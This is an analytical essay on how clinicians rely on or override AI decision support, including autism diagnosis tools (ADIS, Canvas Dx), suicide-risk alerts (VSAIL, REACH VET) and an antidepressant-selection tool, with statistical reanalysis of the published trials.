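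Selective acceptance can leave her worse off than having no AI. In about 7% of all cases, both she and the AI choose the wrong diagnosis. Without the AI, doubt might have led her to ask another question, but the AI's agreement may persuade her to stop. *When two wrongs don't make a right* tested for this effect in 28 pathology experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. When the AI's advice mirrored an expert's flawed estimate, the expert's answers tended to align more closely with the advice. Time pressure appeared to weaken the effect.

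### When agreement is good evidence

A psychiatrist can still reasonably trust advice more because it agrees with her own judgment. When she and the AI make independent errors, as in the example, their agreement gives her good reason to be more confident.

How she should respond to disagreement depends on which of them is more likely to be right about this patient. Let *c* be her chance of being right and *q* the AI's. With two possible diagnoses and independent errors, the chance that the AI is right when they disagree is

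q(1 − c) / [q(1 − c) + c(1 − q)]

This probability exceeds one half exactly when *q* is greater than *c*. With *c* at 0.66 and *q* at 0.80, it is 0.67, and she does better to switch. But if the patient has an unmistakable history and her own chance of being right is 0.90, it falls to 0.31, and she should keep her diagnosis. Bashkirova and Krpan's self-described experts would be right to be sceptical if they were more accurate than the AI, but claimed expertise is a poor guide to accuracy. Boberg and colleagues found that doctors with 15 years' experience did not agree with one another about diagnoses significantly more than beginners did.

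Clinicians seldom know *q*, and in psychiatry they may never learn whether a diagnosis was correct. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2018) studied how people judge advisers without such feedback. In their first experiment, 46 volunteers decided which of two briefly shown boxes held more dots, stated their confidence, heard a virtual adviser's opinion and answered again. The half who never learned whether they had been right could still tell more accurate advisers from less accurate ones. Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people use their own confidence in place of feedback, so that someone who is sure of an answer infers that an adviser who disagrees is probably wrong and trusts that adviser less in future.

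Judging an AI by how often it agrees with the clinician works only if the clinician is right more often than chance and the AI's errors are independent of hers. It is also slow when she is often wrong. A psychiatrist who chooses between two diagnoses and is right 66% of the time would agree with an 80%-accurate AI in about 60% of cases and with a 60%-accurate one in about 53%. She would need more than 900 cases with each to have a good chance of detecting that difference. The difference is easier to detect in cases she is sure about. If she is right in 94% of them, the agreement rates are 76% and 59%. But those are the easy cases, and an AI that does well on them may still fail on the ones where she needs help.

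People who judge an adviser by agreement will overrate one who makes the same mistakes they do. Pescetelli and Yeung found that people with and without feedback differed in predictable ways when advisers' mistakes overlapped with their own. A psychiatrist and a language model may agree only because both worked from a referral letter containing the words "recurrent depression".

*Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) found in randomised experiments that when people had no information about a model's performance, its agreement with them on decisions they felt sure about influenced how much they relied on it. That influence changed once they saw how well the model did overall. For a psychiatrist, the useful figure would be the AI's accuracy on patients similar to the one she is assessing, measured against diagnoses made by clinicians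 who had not seen its output.

### Justified scepticism and under-reliance

Only a reference standard can show whether a clinician who rejected AI output under-relied on it. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* used one for ear images. Clinicians initially disagreed with the AI in 499 assessments and rejected its recommendation in 104 of them. Their final diagnosis was correct in 33 of the 104, so the AI must have been wrong in those cases. Their final diagnosis was wrong in the other 71, and they under-relied on the AI in any of those where it was right.

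Otology professors rejected the AI's advice most often, in 34% of disagreements, and were right in 11 of those 26 cases. Senior residents rejected it least often, in 16% of disagreements, but a larger share of their rejections were right (14 of 30). Junior residents rejected it in 20% and were right in 8 of 48 cases. The numbers are small, but they show why a high rejection rate does not in itself demonstrate expert judgement.

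A psychiatrist can't score her decisions to accept or reject AI advice during an appointment, but she can examine her reasons for them. Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence* describes "rejection bias" as dismissing AI recommendations without due consideration when they contradict clinical intuition. This definition concerns how the clinician decides rather than whether she is right. A psychiatrist will sometimes reject correct advice after considering it carefully, or be right by luck after dismissing advice carelessly.

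The Canadian experiment suggests one way to examine a clinician's reason for discounting AI advice. Before she has read the note, it is relevant that AI wrote the summary, because some software makes many mistakes. Once she has compared the summary with the note, who wrote the summary should matter much less. If she still rates it lower than she would rate the same words from a colleague, the AI label is influencing her more than the content is.

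Disagreement about a diagnosis calls for the same kind of check. Suppose an AI report suggests bipolar disorder for the 34-year-old man, but his psychiatrist believes he has depression. If she asks him and his family about periods of little sleep, high energy and reckless spending, and they describe none, she has a reason to reject the suggestion that would be just as good if a colleague had made it. If she rejects it without asking, because depression already seems obvious, his record will omit the two weeks last spring.

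## Autism diagnosis with AI support

Clinicians diagnose autism from behaviour, and much of the evidence about a young child may be scattered through years of notes. Two systems try to help clinicians without encouraging them to accept wrong answers. ADIS, a research tool, underlines the sentences behind its suggested diagnosis. Canvas Dx, a commercial device, gives no result when it cannot classify a child with confidence.

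### How ADIS reaches a suggestion

*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, a preprint by Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), describes and tests Autism Diagnostic Identification Software (ADIS). ADIS uses BioBERT, a language model, to classify text rather than write it. The software splits a child's record into sentences and estimates the probability that each one describes any of seven DSM-5 criteria for autism. Criteria A1 to A3 concern social communication, and B1 to B4 concern restricted or repetitive behaviour. A1, for example, covers deficits in social-emotional reciprocity, such as failure of back-and-forth conversation (Leroy, Bisht and colleagues, 2025, *Deep learning for autism detection using clinical notes*). ADIS labels the sentence "He does not interact much with other children" as A1.

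A rule then counts the criteria. DSM-5 requires all three A criteria and at least two of the four B criteria, so missing the only sentence about one A criterion is enough to change the suggestion to "no autism". Long records make this less likely because they tend to describe the same behaviour more than once. The count leaves out other DSM-5 requirements, such as that symptoms began early in life and impair daily functioning.

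The main screen shows the record one sentence per line, with each criterion underlined in a different colour. Other tabs list the labelled sentences. Above them are the suggested diagnosis and the number of A and B criteria found. A slider sets how strict the labelling is. A lenient setting might accept a 30% probability that a sentence meets a criterion, and a strict one might require 70%. The screen does not show these probabilities, but moving the slider updates the underlining and can reverse the suggested diagnosis.

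### What 84 decisions can show

Leroy and colleagues tested ADIS with paediatric clinicians and trainees, including medical students. The abstract and results give 21 participants, but the methods section gives 22. Participants made 84 decisions, which matches 21 people reviewing four cases each. The tables show that 11 of the 21 (52%) had completed their medical training, but the abstract gives 48%.

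Each participant reviewed four real, de-identified records, two with ADIS and two without. The researchers chose eight cases in all and deliberately included two, called River and Obany, where ADIS initially suggested the wrong diagnosis. After each case, participants decided whether to refer the child for an autism evaluation, and the researchers scored that decision against an expert's diagnosis. This scoring is harsh, because referring a child with worrying signs can be sensible even if the child turns out not to be autistic.

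| Correct decisions | ADIS right | ADIS wrong | Without ADIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| In training | 11 of 16 (69%) | 0 of 4 (0%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| Training completed | 9 of 16 (56%) | 4 of 6 (67%) | 15 of 22 (68%) |
| Everyone | 20 of 32 (62.5%) | 4 of 10 (40%) | 28 of 42 (67%) |

Overall accuracy was 57% with ADIS and 67% without it, a difference of four decisions that was not statistically significant. The trainees' accuracy of 0% is based on only four decisions by four people. The 95% confidence interval for 0 out of 4 runs from 0% to about 60%, and one correct answer would have raised their accuracy to 25%.

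Leroy and colleagues report a significant interaction (p = 0.031), meaning that a wrong suggestion affected trainees and trained clinicians differently. They used analysis of variance, which is poorly suited to yes-or-no outcomes in such small groups. Fisher's exact test, which is designed for small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.08 for the difference between 0 of 4 and 4 of 6.

The four wrong answers also do not prove that the trainees followed ADIS, because nobody recorded their first judgement. If trainees would have got these cases wrong half the time without help, all four answers would have been wrong one time in 16. The best check is to compare decisions on the same case with and without ADIS, which Leroy and colleagues report for River. Both trainees who saw the wrong suggestion made the wrong decision, while three of the four without ADIS were right. Among trained clinicians,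 two of the four who saw the wrong suggestion were right, and neither of the two without ADIS was. Taken literally, these results mean that wrong suggestions made trainees less accurate and trained clinicians more accurate, which mostly shows how unreliable such small counts are.

River's record also included, by mistake, a sentence stating that the child had autism. ADIS suggested that the child did not. Four of the six participants who saw this suggestion got the case wrong, but so did three of the six who had only the record. So even without AI, some participants failed to find or use decisive evidence in a long record.

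Trainees are plausibly more likely to accept wrong AI suggestions because they have less knowledge to challenge them with. The four decisions in the study are a reason to investigate this risk, but they can't show how large it is. Larger studies in radiology can test it better.

### Little sign of a benefit from correct suggestions

Leroy and colleagues conclude that ADIS can help inexperienced clinicians when its suggestion is correct, but trainees scored 69% with a correct suggestion and 65% without ADIS, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Trained clinicians scored lower with correct suggestions (56%) than without ADIS (68%). Copying ADIS every time would have produced 32 correct decisions out of 42 (76%), so the participants as a group would have done better by following it more often.

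The researchers describe the trained clinicians' behaviour as productive scepticism that could become excessive, but it could equally be indifference. These clinicians were right in 67% of cases when ADIS was wrong and 68% when they worked without it, as one would expect if they had ignored it. The study also compares trainees with more experienced doctors, not with autism experts, because completing medical training does not make someone a specialist in the condition.

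Participants were about as confident when ADIS was wrong as when it was right, so their confidence was little help in judging whether to check a decision. It averaged 1.40 when ADIS was wrong and 1.31 when it was right, on a scale from 0 (not confident) to 2 (very confident). Trainees averaged 1.15 with ADIS and 0.70 without it, although they were slightly less accurate with it. Trained clinicians' confidence hardly changed (1.50 with ADIS and 1.45 without). The overall rise in confidence was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.058), although it is described as significant in the discussion section.

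### Does underlining the evidence first help?

ADIS is meant to support clinicians before they decide by pointing them to relevant behaviour, whereas many explanation tools justify a conclusion the AI has already presented. A clinician who reads the underlined sentences first could form her own opinion and notice when the suggested diagnosis doesn't fit. However, Leroy and colleagues acknowledge that they saw the same impact as with "black box" systems, whose workings users cannot see.

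The experiment could not test this idea on its own, because the suggested diagnosis appeared along with the underlining. Participants could read the diagnosis first and then look for sentences that supported it. Separating the two effects would require a group that saw only the underlining. The slider also complicates the results, because ADIS was wrong about River and Obany at its initial setting but may have shown a different suggestion to participants who moved the slider. The published results do not separate decisions by slider setting.

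Underlining also makes it easier to catch a wrong suggestion of autism than a missed case. If ADIS wrongly suggests autism, the clinician can read the underlined sentences and judge whether they describe autistic behaviour. She might see that a child avoids others because he can't hear them. But when ADIS wrongly suggests "no autism", as it did for River, the sentences it failed to label are in plain text, and the underlining draws her attention away from the evidence she needs. A similar problem arose in the antidepressant experiment by Jacobs and colleagues, in which the highlighted facts did not explain why a drug was suitable.

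ADIS highlights only signs of autism. Seven participants asked for clearer links to the DSM-5 criteria or for the software to also mark features unrelated to autism. Evidence of a language disorder or ADHD would give a clinician reason to question the software's suggestion. The slider could also help, because a diagnosis that changes after a small movement is borderline. However, some participants found the slider confusing, and a clinician could move it until ADIS showed the diagnosis she already favored.

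### Canvas Dx and the option of no result

ADIS always suggests an answer, while Canvas Dx can withhold one, which engineers call abstention. Cognoa, a US company, developed Canvas Dx for children aged 18 to 72 months whose development concerns a parent or clinician. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the device in June 2021.

A parent answers a questionnaire and uploads two short home videos, which trained analysts score. The child's doctor answers a separate questionnaire. According to the FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *Cognoa ASD Diagnosis Aid*, the device's algorithm combines the three sets of answers into a number from 1 to 6. The result is positive for autism if the number is above an upper threshold and negative if it is below a lower one. Otherwise, the device reports "No Result", which later versions call "Indeterminate".

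*Evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based medical device for diagnosis of autism* (Megerian, Dey and colleagues, 2022) compared the device's output with specialists' diagnoses in 425 children at 14 US sites. The specialists did not see the device's results.

| Device output | Autistic | Not autistic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 63 | 15 | 78 |
| Negative | 1 | 56 | 57 |
| No result | 58 | 232 | 290 |

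The device gave no result for 68% of the children. Among the 135 who got a result, its sensitivity was 98.4% and its specificity 78.9%. These figures exclude the 58 autistic children who got no result. The device identified 63 of all 122 autistic children, or 52%.

Megerian and colleagues state that without abstention, sensitivity would fall to 51.6% and specificity to 18.5%. They count every missing result as a wrong answer, which could not happen if the device had to choose. Calling all 290 children without a result negative would give a sensitivity of 51.6% and a specificity of 95%, while calling them all positive would give a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 18.5%. A single threshold would fall somewhere between these extremes, so the comparison exaggerates how many errors abstention prevents.

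The trial also provides little evidence that abstention identifies children with complex conditions. Specialists found at least one neurodevelopmental disorder in 91% of the children without a result and 90% of the children with a result. Some children without a result may have had more complicated combinations of conditions, which these percentages would not show.

### How often a device should abstain

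The abstention rate depends on the accuracy the designers require. Cognoa and the FDA agreed that more than 65% of positive results and more than 85% of negative results had to be correct. The company then tried different thresholds on its development data, weighing accuracy against the number of children who would get no result. Moving the thresholds apart generally makes the remaining results more reliable but leaves more children without a result.

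The break-even formula from the first section suggests setting the thresholds so that the device abstains for groups of patients in which its accuracy is below the break-even point. That point differs between users. It equals a trainee's unaided accuracy if she copies every answer, and it is zero for a specialist whom wrong advice never misleads. One pair of thresholds will therefore not suit every user. The choice of thresholds must also account for the different kinds of harm caused by missing autism and diagnosing it wrongly.

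The formula also assumes that clinicians who get no answer perform as well as they would without the device, which may not be true. In the selective-prediction experiment mentioned earlier, clinicians new to AI undertreated more patients when software withheld inaccurate predictions. With Canvas Dx, a doctor may mistake "no result" for "probably not autism". In the trial, a fifth of the children without a result were autistic, compared with 29% of all the children, so a missing result was weak evidence against autism and no basis for ruling it out. The FDA's announcement of the authorisation lists both missing and wrong results as causes of misdiagnosis and delay.

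### What the clinician has to take over

When the device gives no result, the FDA summary recommends further standardised testing. This sends the child back to specialist services, which are already short of capacity. Megerian and colleagues report that families may wait up to 18 months for a specialist's diagnosis, and that primary care doctors in the United States make only about 1% of autism diagnoses. One reason is that many lack the training or confidence to diagnose autism.

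*Integration of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Autism Diagnostic Device* (Sohl, Linstead and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven primary care doctors who used the device with 80 children. Cognoa sponsored the study and employed some of its authors. The device gave no result for 38 children, and the doctors diagnosed eight of them with autism using their own observations and a detailed history. They could do this because they had already taken a course in autism assessment and attended regular case discussions. Four of the seven doctors were unlikely to recommend the device in place of further direct observation when it gave no result. Three agreed that it saved time overall.

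The doctors agreed with all 42 positive or negative results. They saw these results before making the final diagnosis, so their agreement could reflect the device's accuracy, over-reliance on it, or both. Complete agreement is not especially suspicious here, however. The doctors diagnosed 40 of the 42 children with autism, and at the error rates of the earlier trial, such a group would have about one wrong result on average and could easily have none by chance.

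*Integration of an FDA-Authorized Digital Autism Diagnostic Tool* (Resnik, Lane and Turnacioglu, 2026) reports that specialists at a developmental clinic in Washington disagreed with two of the device's 22 results, one positive and one negative, although they had access to its output. One clinician said the device confirmed her impressions without necessarily changing her decisions, and thought it might be more useful to less specialised colleagues. Less specialised clinicians would also find the device's errors harder to spot.

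Responsibility stays with the clinician even when the device gives an answer. The classification order in the Federal Register (2022) requires a label stating that such devices are not for use as a stand-alone diagnostic. To reduce harm from false positives, the FDA summary relies partly on labelling that reminds clinicians to consider how the child presents. But the evidence behind the authorisation did not test whether clinicians would catch the device's errors. In the main trial, the doctors who supplied answers did not see the device's results. A separate usability study found that primary care providers understood the outputs and the need for their own judgement, but it asked what they would do if an output differed from their impression rather than testing whether they could recognise an incorrect one.

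Missing results have become less common. Salomon and colleagues (2025) found that 63% of 254 children assessed after the device's authorisation received a positive or negative result, according to the *Systematic Review of Autism in Women*. In the Washington clinic, 22 of 28 children did. A 2023 threshold change, described in *Compact subsets of autism screening items predict clinical diagnoses*, probably explains part of the improvement, but the groups of children also differed. The FDA (2025) has since cleared a plan that lets Cognoa adjust the thresholds and retrain the model without a new application if it follows agreed testing procedures.

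The device now also divides indeterminate results into low, moderate and high groups. In the company's development data, 5%, 25% and 35% of the children in these groups, respectively, were autistic. This gives doctors more information than an indeterminate result alone, but the word "high" could mislead them, since about two thirds of the children in that group did not have autism.

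## Suicide-risk alerts and the clinicians who override them

A suicide-risk alert prompts the clinician to ask a patient about suicide when software estimates from the patient's records that an attempt is more likely than usual. If the clinician overrides the alert, that conversation usually does not happen. Mistaken overrides are hard to identify because very few of the patients who trigger an alert attempt suicide in the following month.

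### How VSAIL estimates risk

The Vanderbilt Suicide Attempt and Ideation Likelihood model (VSAIL), from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, estimates the probability that a patient will attempt suicide within 30 days. *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model* (Walsh, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) describes its inputs, which all come from routine health records: age, sex, race, diagnoses, medicines, hospital visits over the previous five years, and the level of deprivation in the patient's home area. The software calculates the risk when the patient registers for a visit, so nobody has to fill in a questionnaire.

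The researchers trained VSAIL on 3,250 adults with confirmed suicide attempts and 12,695 without. Attempts were far more common in this sample than among ordinary patients, so the researchers later recalibrated the model's probabilities using five months of outcomes at the hospital. According to *Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning*, from 2019 VSAIL calculated patients' risk at the start of routine visits without showing it to clinicians.

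### A pop-up against a passive warning

*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of two ways of showing the risk model's result. The trial ran from August 2022 to February 2023 in three Vanderbilt neurology clinics, which treated movement disorders, neuromuscular disorders, and behavioural and cognitive problems. Some neurological conditions, such as Huntington's disease, carry a higher risk of suicide, but the clinics did not screen every patient for it.

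VSAIL put the risk at 2% or more in 596 of 7,732 visits (8%), involving 561 patients. For about half of these visits, chosen at random, a pop-up window interrupted the clinician. For the rest, the words "elevated suicide risk score" appeared in a panel of patient information, and the clinician had to move the cursor over them to open the same window.

| | Pop-up (289 visits) | Passive warning (307 visits) |
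|---|---|---|
| Clinician decided to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Notes contained an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

Clinicians shown the pop-up decided to assess about 11 times as often as those without it (odds ratio 17.7, 95% confidence interval 6.4 to 48.8). Walsh and colleagues describe this as an 18-fold higher rate, but an odds ratio overstates the ratio of two rates when one of them is as high as 42%.

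The researchers recorded a decision to assess a patient when the clinician selected it in the alert, and two reviewers then searched the notes for evidence of an assessment. They found none for 58 of the 121 decisions in the pop-up group. Some of these clinicians may have asked about suicide without writing it in the note. Of the 40 comments that clinicians typed into the alert, 32 reported whether they had screened the patient or that the result was negative. Others may have clicked to close the window, or meant to ask and run out of time. Vanderbilt University Medical Center did not clearly distinguish decisions from completed assessments in its announcement, which stated that the pop-ups led doctors to conduct assessments for 42% of alerts.

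Counting recorded decisions may also exaggerate the pop-up's advantage, because a clinician in the passive group who asked about suicide without opening the warning had not recorded a decision. The notes are therefore the better measure, and they still show a large difference.

In the same clinics a year earlier, the notes of 64 out of 832 comparable visits (8%) contained an assessment. The rate was nearly three times as high in the pop-up group (22%) but only half as high in the passive group (4%). That drop may be due to a difference in counting. In each trial group, the published total of documented assessments equals the number that followed a decision in the alert, whereas the count for the earlier year covered all assessments in the notes. If the trial totals leave out assessments clinicians made on their own initiative, both trial rates are too low.

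### Why most flags are false alarms

The silent test of VSAIL shows how often a flag precedes a suicide attempt. It covered inpatient, emergency and day-surgery visits, not neurology clinics. Walsh and colleagues published results by level of predicted risk, and these are the figures for settings that did not screen everyone, using the trial's 2% threshold:

| Predicted risk | Attempt recorded within 30 days | No attempt recorded | Total |
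|---|---|---|---|
| 2% or more | 29 | 6,488 | 6,517 |
| Below 2% | 29 | 58,852 | 58,881 |
| Total | 58 | 65,340 | 65,398 |

The model flagged 10% of visits, including half of those that preceded a suicide attempt (29 of 58). Only one in 225 flagged visits preceded an attempt.

The cause is the low base rate, which is how often the outcome occurs in the whole group. Only 58 of 65,398 visits, or about one in 1,130, preceded an attempt. Let *s* be the share of these visits that the model flags, *f* the share of other visits that it flags by mistake, and *r* the base rate. The proportion of flags that are correct is then

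s·r / [s·r + f·(1 − r)]

With *s* at 0.50, *f* at 0.10 and *r* at 0.0009, about 0.4% of VSAIL's flags would be correct. A model that flagged 90% of the visits before an attempt, with the same rate of mistaken flags, would still raise about 125 false alarms for every correct one. If attempts followed one visit in ten, more than a third of VSAIL's flags would be correct, even though the model would be no better at telling patients apart.

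A flag can still be useful, because a flagged visit was about nine times as likely as an unflagged one to precede an attempt. Walsh and colleagues assume that a face-to-face screen takes one minute on average, so screening 225 flagged patients would take less than four hours. If the screen and the help that followed prevented one in ten attempts, preventing one attempt would take 2,250 screens, or about 38 hours, plus the time needed for patients who required more than a screen. Many health services would accept that workload. Screening patients who would not have attempted suicide may also uncover distress that deserves attention, since about one in 23 visits in the model's highest-risk group preceded a recorded episode of suicidal thoughts.

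By the same arithmetic, the flag alone does not justify stronger action. Admitting 225 people to hospital because one of them will attempt suicide would harm many patients who did not need admission. A clinician should therefore treat the flag as a reason to ask about suicide, and base any further decision on the patient's answers and the rest of the assessment.

### Whether the overrides were wrong

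Clinicians did not agree to assess the patient in 168 of the 289 visits with a pop-up (58%). None of the 561 patients in the trial had a recorded suicide attempt or episode of suicidal thoughts in the next 30 days, but this is weak evidence that the overrides were sound. At a rate of one attempt per 225 flags, 168 overrides chosen at random would be followed by fewer than one attempt on average, and by none almost half the time. The researchers also searched only Vanderbilt's records, which could miss attempts treated elsewhere.

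The absence of attempts suggests that the probabilities behind the alert were too high. The average predicted risk was about 3.3%, which implies some 19 attempts among the 561 patients. The researchers found none, and most of the patients had no documented assessment that could have prevented one. Zero attempts in 596 visits is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.5%, far below the 2% threshold. In the hospital figures, only 0.4% of visits with a predicted risk of at least 2% preceded an attempt, which also suggests that the model overstated high risks. A neurologist who doubted that her patient had a 3% chance of attempting suicide that month was probably right, though she could still have had good reason to ask the patient about suicide.

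Whether an override was reasonable depends on what the clinician knew. Repeating the questions might add little if a psychiatrist had assessed the patient the day before, but if the clinician was running late and had never discussed the patient's mood, the override meant missing an easy chance to ask about it. The published data do not separate these cases. Clinicians called the alert inappropriate for the patient in only four comments and described deferring the screening in two.

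If clinicians override alerts well, patients whose alerts they reject should also have a lower risk than those whose alerts they accept. The trial recorded no suicide attempts, so it cannot show whether this was true. Walsh and colleagues acknowledge that it was also too small to show whether the alerts prevent attempts, and it had no randomised group that received ordinary care without a warning.

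### When alerts are frequent, and when none appears

Alert fatigue is the tendency to dismiss warnings with less thought after seeing many of them, and false alarms encourage it. If every flag in the three clinics had produced a pop-up, the 71 clinicians would have seen about 17 each per year. If one alert in 225 preceded an attempt, as at the hospital, the average clinician would wait about 13 years to see one that did. She could not learn from experience whether the alerts were any good, and would mostly remember patients who said they were fine.

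The trial was a weak test of alert fatigue because each clinician received only about four pop-ups in six months. A clinician who also gets warnings about drug interactions, overdue tests and infections has more reason to dismiss an alert without reading it. Walsh and colleagues note that clinicians prefer passive warnings even though they know they may overlook them. Raising the alert threshold would produce fewer alerts but miss more of the patients who go on to attempt suicide.

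A clinician may also take the absence of an alert as a sign that the patient is safe. This would lead to omission errors, one possible explanation for the missing depression codes in visits with AI scribes. Half of the attempts in the hospital data followed unflagged visits. Knowing that a visit was unflagged lowers the estimated chance of an attempt from about one in 1,130 to one in 2,030, too small a change to outweigh a worrying remark or a relative's concern. If no alert appears for the 34-year-old man with early waking and low mood, his psychiatrist still needs to ask him about suicide.

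Nobody has shown that clinicians ask fewer unflagged patients about suicide once they know VSAIL is running. The trial randomised only flagged visits, so it could not test for this effect. Testing for it would require comparing assessments of unflagged patients in clinics with and without the alerts.

### Risk flags in mental health clinics

The trial's doctors worked in neurology, and psychiatrists might respond differently. Psychiatrists routinely ask about suicide, and may have better grounds for overriding this particular model. In the silent test, VSAIL scored 0.80 for accuracy across the medical centre but 0.54 in behavioural health. The score is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen visit that preceded a suicide attempt as higher risk than one that did not, so guessing would score 0.50. Walsh and colleagues suggest that the score was lower in behavioural health because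 psychiatric patients share many of the risk factors the model uses, and because treatment may prevent some of the attempts it predicts.

Richards, Yarborough and colleagues (2022), in *Implementation of Suicide Risk Estimation Analytics to Support Mental Health Care*, studied a different model in the mental health clinics of Kaiser Permanente Washington, a US health system. Patients already completed the PHQ-9, whose ninth question covers thoughts of death or self-harm. If they reported such thoughts on more than half the days, the record prompted the clinician to complete a detailed suicide-risk interview. The new model added a flag to the appointment schedule when it estimated a patient's risk of a suicide attempt within 90 days at 3% or more. Clinicians were supposed to give flagged patients the same interview regardless of how they answered the ninth question.

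| Answer of flagged patients to the ninth question | Visits | Risk interview completed |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent thoughts of death or self-harm | 57 | 54 (95%) |
| No such thoughts, or infrequent ones | 75 | 10 (13%) |
| Questionnaire not completed | 29 | 1 (3%) |

The flag was meant to add information in the last two groups, yet clinicians completed the interview in only 11 of those 104 visits. Fifty of the 75 patients in the middle row had reported thoughts of death or self-harm on several days, so patients' denial of such thoughts cannot explain most of these overrides. The other 29 patients had not completed the questionnaire, so clinicians had no written answer to compare with the flag.

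The form of the warning may explain much of the gap. Frequent suicidal thoughts triggered an established prompt in the record, while the model only marked the schedule, so these clinicians did not necessarily trust patients' answers more than the model. Some clinicians may also have asked about suicide without completing the formal interview. But the study records what mental health clinicians did with real patients, unlike the vignette experiments in which psychiatrists only gave AI advice lower ratings.

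In interviews, eight of the clinicians described concerns that included the flag's accuracy, inefficient software, a lack of follow-up, and liability once they knew about a risk. Patients feared that a flag could lead to coercive care. *Clinical implementation of suicide risk prediction models in healthcare* reports that the Washington clinics used a short information card instead of further training, which some clinicians found insufficient. Clinicians in that study also worried that colleagues who misunderstood a risk result might overreact and stigmatise the patient.

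### REACH VET and required follow-up

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has used a suicide-risk model nationally since 2017, in a programme called REACH VET. Every month, the model identifies the 0.1% of patients at each medical facility with the highest predicted risk, whether or not they have an appointment. According to GAO's *Veteran Suicide* (2022), a review by the US Congress's audit office, a coordinator assigns each newly identified veteran to a clinician, who must review the veteran's care, contact the veteran to discuss further help and write a note about it. Managers can track these steps on a dashboard.

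Clinicians did not comply fully at first. *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) reports that clinicians reviewed the care of 46% of newly identified veterans in March 2017 and 88% in December 2018. The share of veterans they tried to contact rose from 43% to 86%, and about seven in ten of those attempts succeeded. VA officials told GAO that both reviews and attempted contacts had reached 99% by June 2022.

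Named responsibility, a required note and monitoring probably explain much of the contrast with Kaiser's neglected flag. A completed step does not show how carefully the clinician thought about the veteran, so changes in care are more informative. Among identified veterans without a recent safety plan, which sets out what a person will do in a suicidal crisis, 16.8% received one within six months, compared with 12.8% of similar veterans before the programme. The rate barely changed over the same period among veterans just below the risk threshold. Most of these identified veterans did not get a new plan, though some may not have needed one.

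Clinicians can separately mark a veteran's record as high risk based on their own assessment. About 76% of the veterans whom the model identified between 2017 and 2021 had no such mark beforehand, and 7% of those received one later. This suggests that clinicians rarely agreed with the model about how urgent the risk was. However, the absence of a mark does not mean that they rejected the model, because the programme asked them to review care and make contact, not to mark the record.

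Officials at all seven facilities that GAO consulted said they already knew most of the veterans on the model's lists, and 72% of identifications were repeats. To limit the extra work, the programme lets clinicians decide whether a repeat calls for another contact, so some overrides are an accepted part of the system.

Low base rates are a problem here too. Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET*, applied the model to five months of data from 2018. Of about 6,276 veterans in the high-risk group each month, an average of 3.4 died by suicide within 30 days, and 325 (5.2%) attempted or died by suicide. About 98% of suicide deaths occurred outside the group. Only about 179 veterans in the whole system died by suicide each month, so even a perfect model, if it flagged a group that size, would have flagged mostly people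 who did not die by suicide.

McCarthy and colleagues compared veterans identified by the programme with those just below the threshold, before and after it began. Documented suicide attempts fell by five percentage points in the adjusted analysis and two in the unadjusted one. The study was not randomised, and the groups' earlier trends differed slightly, so the programme may not have caused all of the fall. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans*, found no association between the programme and suicide deaths over up to two years. They calculated that detecting a 10% difference over one year would take about 1.4 million patients, so a modest benefit remains possible.

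These results concern the original model. The version that VA introduced in 2025 takes account of military sexual trauma and partner violence and no longer uses race or ethnicity, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025). Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* reports that the new version identifies cases better, but this doesn't show how psychiatric clinicians will use the list it produces. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* describes a trial that will test this more directly by introducing a suicide-risk model in behavioural health clinics at three large health systems. In usual care there, the process may stop when a patient skips the questionnaire or denies suicidal thoughts. In Washington, it stopped for most such patients even when they had been flagged.

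## A trial of software-guided antidepressant prescribing

Suicide-risk programmes have changed what clinicians do, but researchers have not shown that these programmes prevent deaths. The evidence that following software can help patients is better for antidepressant prescribing. In *A Decision-Support System to Personalize Antidepressant Treatment in Major Depressive Disorder* (Cipriani, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026), fewer patients stopped treatment early when a web tool called PETRUSHKA helped choose their drug.

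### How PETRUSHKA proposes three drugs

Ostinelli, Jaquiery and colleagues (2025) describe the tool in *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression*. The clinician and patient use it together during a consultation, once they have agreed to start an antidepressant. The patient gives personal details, symptoms and previous treatments, and can name the side effects she most wants to avoid. The clinician adds other illnesses and medicines, and can exclude unsuitable drugs. All this takes three minutes, according to the University of Oxford's *Digital tool that personalises antidepressant treatment significantly improves outcomes* (2026).

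PETRUSHKA relies on statistical and machine learning models rather than a language model. Its developers used the health records of 187,757 English patients taking fluoxetine to predict how severe a patient's symptoms would be after eight weeks on that drug. They used 130 randomised trials, with about 40,000 participants, to estimate how other antidepressants compare with it:

predicted score on drug X = predicted score on fluoxetine + predicted difference between X and fluoxetine

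The tool makes similar estimates of the patient's chance of stopping each drug and of having each of 30 side effects. It then scores every drug from 0 to 1, with efficacy, discontinuation and side effects each counting for a third. The patient's preferences determine how the last third is divided among the side effects, so drugs that cause weight gain rank lower for a patient who is especially worried about it.

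These preferences may account for much of the personalisation. The tool compares drugs on discontinuation and side effects by applying the same odds ratios to every patient, so a patient's age or illnesses can change her predicted risk of nausea, but not which drug is most likely to cause it. Personal characteristics can change how the drugs rank on a single outcome only in the efficacy model.

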